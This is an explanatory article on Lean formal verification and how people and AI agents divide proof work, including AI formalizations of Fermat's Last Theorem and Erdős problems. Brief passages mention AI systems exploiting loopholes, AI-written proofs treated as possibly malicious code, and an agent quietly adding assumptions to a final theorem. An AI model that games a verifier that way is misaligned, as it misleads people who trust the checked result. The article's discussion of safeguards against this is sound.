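# Human and AI collaboration in formal verification, and whether people can supervise reasoning they do not understand

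## Formal proof and machine checking

Formal verification means writing a claim and its proof in an exact artificial language, so that a computer program can check that every step follows from what came before. These programs are called proof assistants, and the best known are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them to verify theorems, and engineers use them to show that software meets its requirements. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for checking software and soon spread to mathematics. It is now the usual choice for AI systems that do mathematics.

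People used to write formal proofs slowly, by hand. AI systems now produce proofs too long for anyone to read. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians can accept such a proof because a small program has checked it. A five-line proof is checked in the same way, and the process is much easier to see there.

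### A statement and its proof

A statement is a claim, which may be true or false, and a proof is an argument that establishes it. Mathematicians tend to call both "the theorem", as Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, remarks in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean keeps the two strictly separate. Anyone can name the statement 2 + 2 = 5 in a Lean file, and the file will compile without an error because the statement is a well-formed claim. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a page of guidelines for people who think they have proved something, warns newcomers that naming a claim in this way does not prove it.

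Take the fact that the sum of two odd numbers is even. On paper the proof is one line: the numbers have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum is twice a + b + 1. Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, contains the same fact, and with the two definitions it needs (lightly adapted here) it looks like this:

```
def Even (a : α) : Prop := ∃ r, a = r + r
def Odd  (a : α) : Prop := ∃ k, a = 2 * k + 1

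lemma Odd.add_odd : Odd m → Odd n → Even (m + n) := by
  rintro ⟨a, rfl⟩ ⟨b, rfl⟩
  use a + b + 1
  rw [two_mul, two_mul]
  ac_rfl
```

The first line means that a number a is even if there is some r such that a equals r plus r. The second means that a number a is odd if there is some k such that a equals twice k plus one. The lemma that follows is named `Odd.add_odd`. Its statement, between the colon and `:=`, is that if m and n are odd, then m plus n is even. Everything after `:=` is the proof.

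The word `by` announces that the proof will consist of tactics. A tactic is an instruction that changes what remains to be proved, and the proof is complete when nothing remains. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, compares the process to a game in his slides *Lean* (2026): the screen shows the current goal and the known facts, and each tactic is a move. The four moves here are:

- `rintro ⟨a, rfl⟩ ⟨b, rfl⟩`: "Suppose both numbers are odd. Then each is twice something plus one; call the two somethings a and b." The goal becomes to show that (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) is even.
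- `use a + b + 1`: "The number to add to itself is a + b + 1." One equation still needs a proof, (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = (a + b + 1) + (a + b + 1).
- `rw [two_mul, two_mul]`: "Write twice a as a plus a, and twice b as b plus b." `two_mul` is the name of a fact already in the library.
- `ac_rfl`: "Both sides now add up the same things in a different order, so they are equal."

The symbol α stands for any number system with a reasonable addition and multiplication, so the lemma covers much more than whole numbers. In the rational numbers, where any number can be halved, every number is both odd and even by this definition, so the lemma is true but trivial. A formal definition means exactly what is written, whatever the reader associates with the word "odd".

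### From tactics to a proof term

The tactics are instructions for building a single expression called a proof term. The kernel, the part of Lean that checks whether a proof is valid, examines only this term, not the tactics.

Proof terms rest on an idea from programming. Every expression in Lean has a type: the type of 7, for instance, is "natural number". Statements are types as well, and a proof of a statement is an expression that has this statement as its type. To check a proof is therefore to check that an expression has the type that its author claims for it. A person can write a short proof term directly. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Ring.Parity*, a browsable copy of the library file on even and odd numbers, has this one for the fact that twice a number is even:

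```
lemma even_two_mul (a : α) : Even (2 * a) := ⟨a, two_mul _⟩
```

Under the definition of `Even`, a proof that 2a is even must supply a number r and a reason why 2a equals r + r. The angle brackets contain only the number a, which serves as r, and the library fact `two_mul`, which gives the reason. The proof term for the sum of two odd numbers is larger but has the same form. It is a function that takes evidence that m and n are odd and returns a number together with a reason why m + n is that number added to itself.

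Lean processes the text of a proof in three stages before the kernel checks it. *Lecture 5 — Advanced Lean*, from a university course, calls them parsing, macro expansion and elaboration. Parsing turns the characters into a tree of expressions, and macro expansion replaces shorthand with what it abbreviates. Elaboration runs the tactics and fills in whatever the author left out, such as what the underscore after `two_mul` above stands for, or which of many possible additions a plus sign refers to. The result is a term in what *Terms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, calls a minimal core language, where nothing is left implicit.

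The size of the term depends on the tactic. `simp`, which simplifies an expression by repeated rewriting, produces a long explicit chain of steps. `decide`, which handles questions that a calculation can settle, can prove 2 + 2 = 4 with a very small term, because the kernel does the calculation itself during the check. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, from the same course, uses these two cases to show that a short proof term may take much more checking than a long one.

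### What the kernel does

The kernel has few rules, and each is local. Under a typical rule, if f is a proof of "P implies Q" and p is a proof of P, then f applied to p is a proof of Q. If p proves something other than P, the kernel rejects the whole term. Applying this rule doesn't require understanding why P implies Q or what P and Q are about.

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a proof checker, describes the procedure. The kernel goes through a project's definitions and theorems in order. For each one, it checks that the name is new and that the statement is a well-formed type. For a theorem, it then works out, rule by rule, which statement the proof term proves and compares the result with the declared statement. The two match if they become the same once the kernel has unfolded the definitions and done the calculations its rules allow, even if they were written differently.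 This relation is called definitional equality.

Suppose a faulty tactic had used a + b in the odd-numbers proof where a + b + 1 belongs. The remaining equation would be (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = (a + b) + (a + b), which is false for whole numbers. A worse tactic might still construct some term and submit it as a proof. The kernel would compute what the term proves, find that it differs from the equation, and reject the term. Lean's reference manual can therefore state that bugs in tactics do not endanger the soundness of the system, because every tactic has to produce a term that the kernel checks.

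For the same reason, the kernel's check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. A tactic is a program that searches for a proof, and it can be as clever, sloppy or opaque as its programmer likes. A language model that suggests tactics is another source of candidate proofs. In a demonstration in De Moura's slides, he leaves out the proof that twice the sum of the numbers up to n is n(n + 1), and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fills it in. The kernel would have received the same term if a student had typed the same lines. Computer scientists call this design the de Bruijn criterion. Adam Chlipala, quoted in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, says that one can ignore possible bugs in the search for a proof and rely on a relatively small program that checks the result. The Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same division, in which tactics build a proof term and a kernel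 verifies it.

Authorship does matter outside the kernel, because compiling a Lean project runs the project's code, which can in principle alter how Lean interprets a statement or damage the computer. The manual's chapter on validating proofs therefore recommends different precautions for honest and "malicious" code, and it puts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in the malicious class. This classification is a precaution and implies nothing about any AI system's intentions. The remedy is to compile the project in an isolated environment, export the finished proof terms as plain data, and check the data elsewhere. Independent kernels written in other programming languages can check the same export, which guards against faults in the official kernel.

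### Axioms and missing proofs

Proofs in Lean start from its core rules and three further principles that mathematicians use all the time. The Lean manual's chapter *Axioms* lists them. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. When a relation sorts objects into classes, `Quot.sound` makes the classes of two related objects equal. `Classical.choice` allows picking an element from anything that is not empty, and together with the other two it yields the principle that every statement is either true or false.

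Users can add their own axioms, but the kernel offers no protection against false ones, because Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is true or even consistent with the others. The chapter gives a two-line proof that 2 = 5. The first line declares a false statement as an axiom, and the second validly derives the equation from it, since anything follows from a falsehood. An accepted proof therefore establishes only that the statement follows from the axioms the proof uses.

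Missing proofs enter the same way. An author who wants to postpone a proof writes the word `sorry` in its place. *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean for programmers from overreacted, uses `sorry` in place of the proof that 2 = 2. This is respectable practice, since it lets people lay out a long argument as a series of claims and fill in the proofs later, in any order. `sorry` uses an axiom named `sorryAx` that proves any statement, so a file that contains it will compile, though with a warning.

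A proof can also have a gap in a lemma that it uses only indirectly. Lean's editor shows two blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, and according to the manual these marks appear even if such a lemma rests on `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals these gaps by listing every axiom that a theorem uses, either directly or through other theorems. For a finished mathematical proof, it should list no axioms beyond the three standard ones. If `sorryAx` appears, part of the proof is missing. If `Lean.trustCompiler` appears, the proof relies on a calculation by ordinary compiled code, and anyone who accepts it has to trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel.

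### Mathlib

The odd-numbers lemma uses `two_mul`, which somebody else proved earlier, and later proofs use the lemma. For example, the library's proof that an odd number plus one is even just cites `Odd.add_odd` and the fact that 1 is odd. Once the kernel has checked a theorem, others can use it by name without rechecking its proof, so formal mathematics accumulates as printed mathematics does. By de Moura's count in May 2026, Mathlib held more than 270,000 theorems in over 2.2 million lines, written by more than 750 contributors.

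Mathlib's definitions matter more than its theorems to someone deciding whether to believe a result, because the kernel has already checked the theorems. No program can check that `Odd` captures what people mean by "odd", or that the far more intricate definitions of modern research capture what mathematicians mean, so people review Mathlib's definitions. Its maintainers have also vetted the formal statements of some famous problems, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis, so that anyone who proves exactly the library's version can rely on that vetting. When a statement needs definitions that Mathlib lacks, the Lean community's guidelines require that a Lean expert be able to confirm that it means what its author claims.

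### Four questions for a checked proof

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by one of its AI models, and about 45 percent of them came with some Lean code. Some readers concluded that those papers must be correct. Others pointed to past bugs in Lean and to the tendency of AI systems to exploit loopholes, and thought that the code showed very little. Buzzard wrote his Xena Project post in reply to both camps. It sets out four questions that one should ask before accepting a claim that a proof "is checked in Lean", above all if an AI system wrote the code. Nine days later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied all four to Alpöge's proof. In brief they are:

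1. **Does the formal statement match the informal one?** Someone has to compare the main statement in the code, along with the definitions beneath it, with the theorem that the paper announces.
2. **Does the code compile?** People other than the author have to build the whole project on their own machines without errors.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** A separate file states the theorem using only trusted definitions, and a comparison tool confirms that the project's final theorem is the same one.
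4. **Is the accepted proof valid?** The kernel, and preferably several independent checkers, have to pass an exported copy of the proof that the project's own code cannot tamper with.

Three of these mostly require computing power and good habits. Confirming that a proof compiles, for example, requires no knowledge of number theory, but it can take a lot of computing power. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines, his computer ran out of memory. He finished only after the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

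Checking that a formal statement matches the intended one is different, because the intended one exists only in people's heads and in their prose. De Moura expects AI systems to write the proofs and even draft the formal statements, while people read each statement and confirm "yes, this is what I meant". On this view, a person could answer for a theorem without following any of its proof. The kernel accepts or rejects a proof without understanding it, which leaves open what the person who relies on the result must still understand.

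## How people and provers divide the work

How much a person has to understand depends on which parts of the work they did. People or programs have to choose the question, state it formally, plan the proof, supply the lemmas and definitions the plan needs, find the formal steps, repair the ones that fail, check the result and explain it. A patient mathematician can do all eight tasks alone. In the largest projects of 2026, people chose the question and AI agents did nearly everything else. An agent here is a language model running inside a program that lets it edit files, run commands and act on the results for hours or days without a person approving each step.

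### One hint and nine lines of Lean

Suppose a mathematician wants a formal proof that there are infinitely many primes and tells an agent only this: "Take a prime factor of N! + 1." (N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N.)

A trained reader can rebuild the argument from the hint. Let p be a prime that divides N! + 1. If p were N or smaller, it would be one of the numbers multiplied together in N!, so it would also divide N!. It would then divide the difference between N! + 1 and N!, which is 1, and no prime divides 1. So p is greater than N. Since this works for every N, there are infinitely many primes.

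Lean needs all of that and a little more:

```
theorem exists_prime_gt (N : ℕ) : ∃ p, N < p ∧ p.Prime := by
  have h : N.factorial + 1 ≠ 1 := by
    have := N.factorial_pos
    omega
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hdvd⟩ := Nat.exists_prime_and_dvd h
  refine ⟨p, ?_, hp⟩
  by_contra hle
  have h1 : p ∣ N.factorial := Nat.dvd_factorial hp.pos (by omega)
  have h2 : p ∣ 1 := (Nat.dvd_add_right h1).mp hdvd
  exact hp.ne_one (Nat.dvd_one.mp h2)
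```

The first line is the statement: for every natural number N there is a prime p greater than N. The agent had to choose this wording because "infinitely many" can be formalized in several ways. The step named `h` shows that N! + 1 is not 1, which most people would omit on paper. Lean requires it because the library fact `Nat.exists_prime_and_dvd` excludes 1, which has no prime factor. (`omega` is a tactic that settles simple whole-number arithmetic.) The `obtain` line takes a prime factor of N! + 1 and calls it p. The next line offers p as the answer, leaving only the claim that p is greater than N. `by_contra` assumes the opposite. Under that assumption p divides N! (`h1`) and hence 1 (`h2`), and the last line derives the contradiction.

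The mathematician's hint accounts for the expression `N.factorial + 1` and the `obtain` line. A competent, patient person could write the rest without another idea. The hint took an idea because the statement doesn't mention factorials, and somebody had to think of a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by any integer from 2 to N. The person who had that idea can be sure of it without reading `h1` or `h2`, but still has to read the first line to know what the agent proved.

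The example is artificial in that Mathlib already contains this theorem as `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, proved using the same N! + 1. A real agent would probably find it and cite it.

### Who does what

The table gives the usual division of the eight tasks in three arrangements. Real projects often mix them.

| Task | A person proving interactively | A shared blueprint | An agent working alone between instructions |
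|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The person | Project leaders | A person |
| Writing the statement | The person | People, though agents may revise lemmas | A person for the final theorem, agents for the lemmas |
| Giving the plan | The person | People or a model draft it, contributors revise it | Agents, often from a published proof |
| Supplying lemmas and definitions | The person and the library | Contributors and the library | Agents and the library |
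| Finding the formal steps | The person, with tactics for routine goals | Whoever takes on a lemma | Agents |
| Repairing failures | The person | Whoever took on the lemma | Agents |
| Checking | The kernel for the proof, the person for the statement | The kernel for the proofs, experts for the statements | The kernel for the proofs, other agents for the lemmas, people for the final statement |
| Explaining | The person | People, largely in the blueprint itself | Agents or people, afterwards |

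Interactive proving, in which a person enters the tactics one at a time, is the oldest arrangement. In 1996 Merriam and Harrison studied how people used such systems and found four activities: planning, reusing earlier work, reflecting on the current goal and articulating commands. Collins, Frieder and colleagues point out in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026) that AI tools can now help with any of the four. Earlier automation mostly helped with the commands. For instance, Isabelle's Sledgehammer passes the current goal to several automatic provers and, if one succeeds, turns the result into a step that Isabelle can check.

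A blueprint is a public plan of the proof, written in ordinary mathematical language. It lists the definitions, the intermediate lemmas and the final theorem, and records which of them each lemma uses. A blueprint for the primes theorem might have three lemmas: every number except 1 has a prime factor, every number from 1 to N divides N!, and any number that divides two numbers also divides their difference. Three strangers could each prove one lemma, and a fourth could prove the theorem from the lemmas before any of the others had finished, with `sorry` in place of the missing proofs.

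In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura compares the mathematician in a formalization project to "a program manager who sets the architecture", while people around the world fill the holes in the proof. These plans can be long. The blueprint for the first phase of Buzzard's community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which began in 2024, runs to 86 pages, according to Anthropic. Once the holes are small and precise, it makes little difference whether a volunteer or an AI agent fills them. The formalization of Maryna Viazovska's solution to the sphere packing problem in eight dimensions also began in 2024 as a Lean project, and EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that it was completed with AI.

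In the third arrangement, a person sets a goal, leaves the agent to work and comes back later. The amount of human guidance varies. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls the process "autoformalization" when a language model writes the Lean code with little human input and "semi-autoformalization" when a person guides the definitions and statements. He uses autoformalization to check quickly that a theorem is correct and semi-autoformalization to explore how a proof or a whole field fits together. For the deepest understanding of a single theorem, he still recommends formalization led by a person, who has to work out the best way to state the theorem and the most efficient way to prove it.

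### The agent's loop

An agent rarely writes a correct formal proof at the first attempt, and it doesn't need to. It repeats a short cycle, which for the primes theorem could go like this:

1. Draft. The agent reads the current goal, searches the library for facts that might help and writes a few lines. It might go straight to the `obtain` line and omit the proof that N! + 1 is not 1.
2. Compile. Lean processes the draft and rejects that line.
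3. Read the error. The message gives the position of the fault and the type of the faulty expression, which includes the missing condition.
4. Revise. The agent adds the step `h` and compiles again. It can also try several versions of a step at once and keep one that works.
5. Split the lemma. If a goal resists, the agent states part of it separately, for example "a prime that divides N! + 1 is greater than N". It puts `sorry` in place of that proof, confirms that the theorem follows from the new lemma, and starts the cycle again on the lemma alone.

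Many errors have little to do with mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, describes a file that failed with the message "Ambiguous term". The agent worked out that Mathlib has two things named Gamma, a function on the complex numbers and a family of matrix groups, and decided to write out the full name of the one it meant.

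A proof attempt can also fail because the statement is false. An agent that misremembered the primes argument might try to prove that N! + 1 is always prime. This holds for N = 1, 2 and 3, but 4! + 1 is 25. The agent cannot repair the proof, so it has to change the plan.

In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much each part of such a system contributes. Their agent, released in January 2026, is Claude Code with added tools. One displays Lean's goals and errors, another searches the libraries, and a third lets the agent consult other language models. A fourth produces a proof in ordinary language before the agent writes any Lean. One model drafts this proof and a second reviews it, and the draft is accepted only after passing three reviews in a row. Liu and colleagues gave the agent the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for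 undergraduates, using formal statements written by another team.

The agent solved 11 problems with the tool for ordinary-language proofs and 4 without it. A machine supplied the plan as well as the formal steps, and most of the agent's successes depended on the plan. Criticism also helped on the one problem where Liu and colleagues tested it. The agent completed the formal proof in 5 rounds when the drafting model revised its proof in response to the critic, but had not finished after 10 when the model wrote a fresh proof each time.

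On the twelfth problem, the agent kept getting stuck on one lemma. Liu and colleagues suspected that its context had grown too long for it to follow instructions well, so they split off the lemma and gave it to a second agent, which started with an empty context and a hint from another model. This worked. The problem took 34 hours and a budget of about $1,000, compared with about $50 for most of the others.

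### Two experts and an agent

Research papers lack the clean statements and known difficulty of competition problems, so Liu and colleagues also tried their agent on a recent preprint about the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of bounds on the integral of a product of functions. A Lean expert and a mathematician who had co-written the preprint worked with the agent. Together they produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean in less than two weeks of intermittent work.

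The two people guided the agent by writing hints and editing the blueprint. When the agent tried to prove the final theorem directly, it tended to choose an awkward formulation and get stuck. A stronger mathematical reasoner therefore first broke the theorem into small lemmas, which the agent turned into Lean. When Lean's errors showed that a lemma was wrong, vague or too large, the agent revised the blueprint and continued from the new version. It introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own.

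The agent also changed statements it found to be false. It added the assumption that a parameter, β, was zero to one lemma after finding that the lemma was true only in that case. The lemma covered the degenerate case of a zero-dimensional space, where one might expect the inequality to hold trivially. According to Liu and colleagues, the most that earlier provers could typically do with a doubtful statement was try to prove both it and its negation.

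An agent can safely weaken a lemma because, if it goes too far, the theorem that depends on the lemma no longer follows and the kernel rejects the proof. The final theorem lacks this check because no later proof depends on it. If an agent adds a convenient assumption to the final theorem, the proof can be valid but establish less than people asked for, so a person has to compare the finished statement with the original.

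The two experts had to make up for the agent's weaknesses. It failed completely on one goal because of a conversion between real numbers and non-negative real numbers, which Lean treats as different types. A mathematician would not notice this conversion. The agent finished the proof only after a change to the workflow handled the conversions in advance. It filled small gaps in a well-organised proof neatly, but when it had to prove a whole lemma it tended to write long, disorganised code, and the experts were still simplifying the result when the paper appeared.

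### What people did with a free choice of tools

One successful collaboration shows only what two experts could do. Collins and colleagues used a survey and a controlled experiment to study how people in general work with such tools.

The survey, conducted in October and November 2025, received 31 usable responses from students and researchers with some formalization experience. Of the 27 who described the workflow they wanted, 19 wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, and only 11 mentioned using AI to discover proofs. Eighteen wanted to keep creative or strategic control when they worked with AI, and four did not want to use it at all. The respondents' most common complaint was that the tools were unreliable, but many of those who complained used them anyway.

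The experiment ran from May to August 2025. Seven participants received six problems with written proofs and had to formalize both the statements and the proofs in Lean. They spent one week on three of the problems with only an editor and the Lean compiler, and another week on the remaining three with any AI tools they liked. The order of the two weeks was random. An experienced Lean user then marked each formalization as right or wrong.

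Over the 42 trials, access to tools raised the probability of a correct formalization by 0.30, with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 to 0.50. It had no significant effect on time. The estimate was about 7 minutes more per problem, but the interval, from 44 minutes less to 57 minutes more, is too wide to show whether tools save time or add it.

The study had only seven participants, and the tools they could use included chatbots, code completion and LeanSearch, which finds theorems in the Mathlib library from a plain-language description. One participant said this search was the main thing they missed in the week without tools. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better access to Mathlib, which people wrote, rather than from machine-written proofs.

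Five of the seven participants did most of the formalization themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. Another used one tool for lemmas, a second for routine code and a third to rewrite passages in a different style. The last, who had little experience of Lean or mathematics, let AI do most of the work and only occasionally edited the result. This participant solved one of the six problems, in the week when tools were allowed. One case can't show whether inexperience or reliance on AI caused this result. But it is consistent with the primes example, because someone who can't tell whether a step makes sense can't offer a hint when the machine gets stuck.

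The problems also show that mathematical difficulty poorly predicts how hard a problem is to formalize. One problem is to count the ways dominoes can cover a two-by-three board. A child could work this out, but describing the board and the dominoes in Lean takes effort. Nobody solved the geometry problem, with or without tools. Its written proof places a point on a line so that it forms a certain angle. Any reader would accept this step, but Lean requires a proof that such a point exists. In the number theory problem, which was to find all solutions of an equation, one participant gave a valid proof that every solution has a certain form but did not prove the other half, that every number of that form is a solution.

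All of this predates the wide use of agents such as Claude Code. Participants moved text between tools by hand, which agents now do themselves. Taylor's experience suggests that the required skill has fallen quickly. He took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and describes himself as probably its worst student. He writes that ten hours of class were enough for him to check with confidence that AI-written code formalized his papers correctly, and by March 2026 he and a co-author had two joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen colleagues in his field have since done the same. They are volunteers with an obvious interest in the method, and they were formalizing results they already understood. Collins's participant with little experience had neither that interest nor that understanding.

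### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected that formalizing it would take years. Dozens of Claude agents did so between 7 and 17 August 2026, in about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The people at Anthropic who ran the project wrote the one-line statement of the goal, and the company says they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. They occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

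The first attempts had failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort recovered once the agents used Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, built with two collaborators (DAPLab, 2026). It works like a blueprint that a program keeps up to date. Every statement is a node in a shared graph, with a plain-language description so that others can find it. An agent picks an open statement and proves it, adding further statements below it if the proof needs them. Once every statement under a theorem has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

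The kernel can't detect a false statement that has no proof, and an agent could waste days trying to prove it, so other agents usually checked each statement first. On the last day, one of these checkers approved a false lemma on the basis of a general argument, and another found a counterexample by working out a specific case. On the ninth day, the agents discovered a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and finished that branch of the proof in the afternoon. The agents' time estimates were less reliable than their corrections. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes.

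Even the proof's overall argument had to be partly worked out afterwards. On the sixth day, hours after the agents had completed their version of a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur, a human reviewer remarked that it didn't follow the argument people usually cite. One agent reread the finished statements and agreed, finding that the proof followed a 1977 paper of Mazur's rather than his better-known 1978 paper.

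The people wrote no mathematics during those eleven days, but the agents relied on mathematics that people had already written. The agents followed the argument of Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor, in a simplified form that three mathematicians later wrote. They took the opening steps from the blueprint of Buzzard's project and adapted 106 files from that project and one other. This earlier work corresponds to the hint in the primes example. Anthropic contrasts the agents' work with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann Hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

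When the platform marked the theorem as proved, a team member asked in a chat whether the whole proof was now formalized. An agent replied that the platform had checked about 30,000 statements one at a time, each on the assumption that the ones below it held, but that nobody had yet recompiled the whole tree or confirmed that it contained no circular reasoning. Those checks later passed, and anyone can repeat them because Anthropic published the proof. The account of how the agents worked is harder to verify because it comes from the company, and Claude chose most of the published excerpts.

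The run consumed about six billion tokens of model output, more than most mathematicians could afford. In a smaller, much cheaper experiment, Anthropic researchers took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. They used the same platform and three personal Claude subscriptions.

### From single theorems to libraries

In November 2026 the start-up Axiom Math announced an even larger formalization, of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. According to company figures that Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, AI agents turned roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or some 2,000 lines per page. One of Axiom's Lean experts first taught the agents what good code looks like. The agents then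 found their own tasks and worked in parallel within a loose hierarchy that Axiom gave them.

A reference work is harder to supervise than a theorem because people will use all of its definitions and theorems, so each one has to mean what it should. Anyone who knows some school algebra can read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and once the kernel has accepted a proof of exactly that statement, it no longer matters whether the agents' intermediate definitions were elegant or even sensible. The Stacks Project has no single main statement, so its reviewers have thousands of definitions and theorems to read.

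Axiom's smaller projects divide the work in other ways. In one case from Axiom Math's own list of results, engineers formalizing a published proof in finite group theory found counterexamples to a claim that the proof used. Other proofs of the theorem remained valid, but Axiom's mathematicians developed a new argument, which the company's system, AxiomProver, then formalized. In another case, the company asked AxiomProver to formalize and improve a recent result on the Collatz conjecture, and the system found the improvement itself. Several of the formal proofs on the list assume certain published results. For journals, Axiom pairs a conventional article for human readers with formal statements and proofs from AxiomProver, as Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports.

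Tau Ceti divides the work most explicitly. It is an open library that the Lean FRO, the non-profit behind Lean, is developing with the Mathlib Initiative. People own the roadmaps, which are mostly prose documents about what to formalize and in what order, and other people review every change to them. AI systems write all the mathematics in Lean. A person who finds a fault can report it, but an AI contributor makes the correction.

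AI systems also review the code, following rules that people write and update. The rules require the model to check for statements that don't mean what they should, statements that are only vacuously true, and difficulties that the author has moved elsewhere rather than solved. Each contribution may add at most 3,000 lines. The organisers are testing the reviewers by having people and AI judges compare reviews of the same work.

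Tau Ceti's organisers aim for code that is correct and reusable, and leave clarity and understanding to libraries that people curate, above all Mathlib. They don't think AI review is enough to make a definition trustworthy. They are working on tools that would let people audit long chains of definitions quickly. They expect much of the remaining trust to come from using the definitions, since a wrong one is likely to cause trouble when people try to prove familiar theorems with it.

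## Proofs directed by people who did not follow the formal text

People who direct formal proofs differ in how much of the argument they supply and how much of the result they understand. Some start with a finished proof on paper, and others with little more than a hunch about where to look. Four proofs from 2025 and 2026 cover most of this range. The important facts about each are what the person supplied, read and understood, what programs checked, and what people learned afterwards.

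### A page of algebra in 33 minutes

In 2025 Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, filmed himself formalizing a one-page proof in Lean. He finished in 33 minutes without grasping the overall structure of the argument. DataFunTalk's *Tao Zhe Xuan Shows AI‑Assisted 33‑Minute Blind Proof of a Magma Equation* calls the method a "blind proof".

A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into one, with no further rules. Suppose that the operation in some magma obeys this law for all x, y and z:

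x = (y · x) · ((x · z) · z)

The theorem is that such a magma has only one element. This is far from obvious, and the individual steps of a proof don't make it much clearer. For example, put (w · z) · z in place of x, u · w in place of y, and v in place of z. The first bracket becomes (u · w) · ((w · z) · z), which equals w by the law itself. The result is

(w · z) · z = w · ((((w · z) · z) · v) · v)

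Anyone can confirm this line by substitution, and nobody would guess from it that the magma has one element.

Tao cut the written proof into steps of about this size. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, drafted the Lean skeleton, and a tactic named `canonical` searched for the details. He edited some lines by hand, so he read the code as it appeared and could judge each step. But he contributed no new mathematics and didn't need to know why one step came before another. Lean's kernel checked that the steps fitted together.

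The method worked because the paper proof was sound. If the proof had contained a serious mistake, Lean would have shown Tao which line failed, but he would probably have had to understand the argument to fix it.

### A thousand-dollar problem

In October 2025, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon settled problem 707 on the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a language model wrote the Lean proof of their theorem.

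The problem is about Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a Sidon set because its differences are 1, 2 and 3. It also meets the stronger condition of being a perfect difference set, because on a clock with seven hours its differences in both directions are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each exactly once. Erdős offered $1,000 for determining whether every finite Sidon set is contained in a perfect difference set on some clock.

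Any two numbers belong to some perfect difference set, because a large enough set contains a pair with the same difference, and adding a constant to every element in modular arithmetic moves that pair to the right place. Alexeev and Mixon showed that no perfect difference set contains the five numbers {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. Their paper, *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025), leaves open whether there is a set of three or four numbers that no perfect difference set contains.

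They understood the theorem and had an ordinary argument for it, so they used the formal proof to check that argument. To rely on the formal proof, they had to read the formal statement and the two definitions, but not the steps that the model had written. Their title reverses the familiar phrase "computer-assisted proof". They end by asking when human-assisted proof will become easier than conventional research, which suggests that it was not yet easier in October 2025.

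Marshall Hall had already answered the question in 1947, before Erdős asked it, by publishing a different five-element counterexample. A proof assistant can't detect this kind of oversight because it checks whether a theorem follows from the axioms, not whether it is new.

### More than a million lines about points in the plane

Another Erdős problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for large n, the number is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The exponent decreases towards 1 as n grows.

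An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. According to the energy research group EPRINC (2026), the model received a precise statement of the problem but no research directions, and its run took about 32 hours and cost roughly $1,000. Mathematicians then checked and improved the proof. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online record of the known bounds, lists a human-verified write-up. By 28 May, the company Logical Intelligence had also claimed a formal version in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026).

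In July, Lean Eval received a 1.2-million-line proof for this problem, labelled "human-in-the-loop". Lean Eval is Lean's public benchmark of hard formalization problems, most of which already have a solution on paper. Its organisers review each problem and fix the formal statement in advance, and the tool Comparator checks every submission against that statement.

The label shows that a person took part but not what they did, which could be anything from suggesting a crucial lemma to restarting a stalled agent. Comparator's verdict is the same either way. The original construction came from a model without human directions, so the person at most helped formalize an idea that a machine had already found. plby's *Erdos90*, a public repository with a formal proof of the construction, keeps the model's original and the version for Lean Eval in separate folders, so anyone can inspect what changed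 between them.

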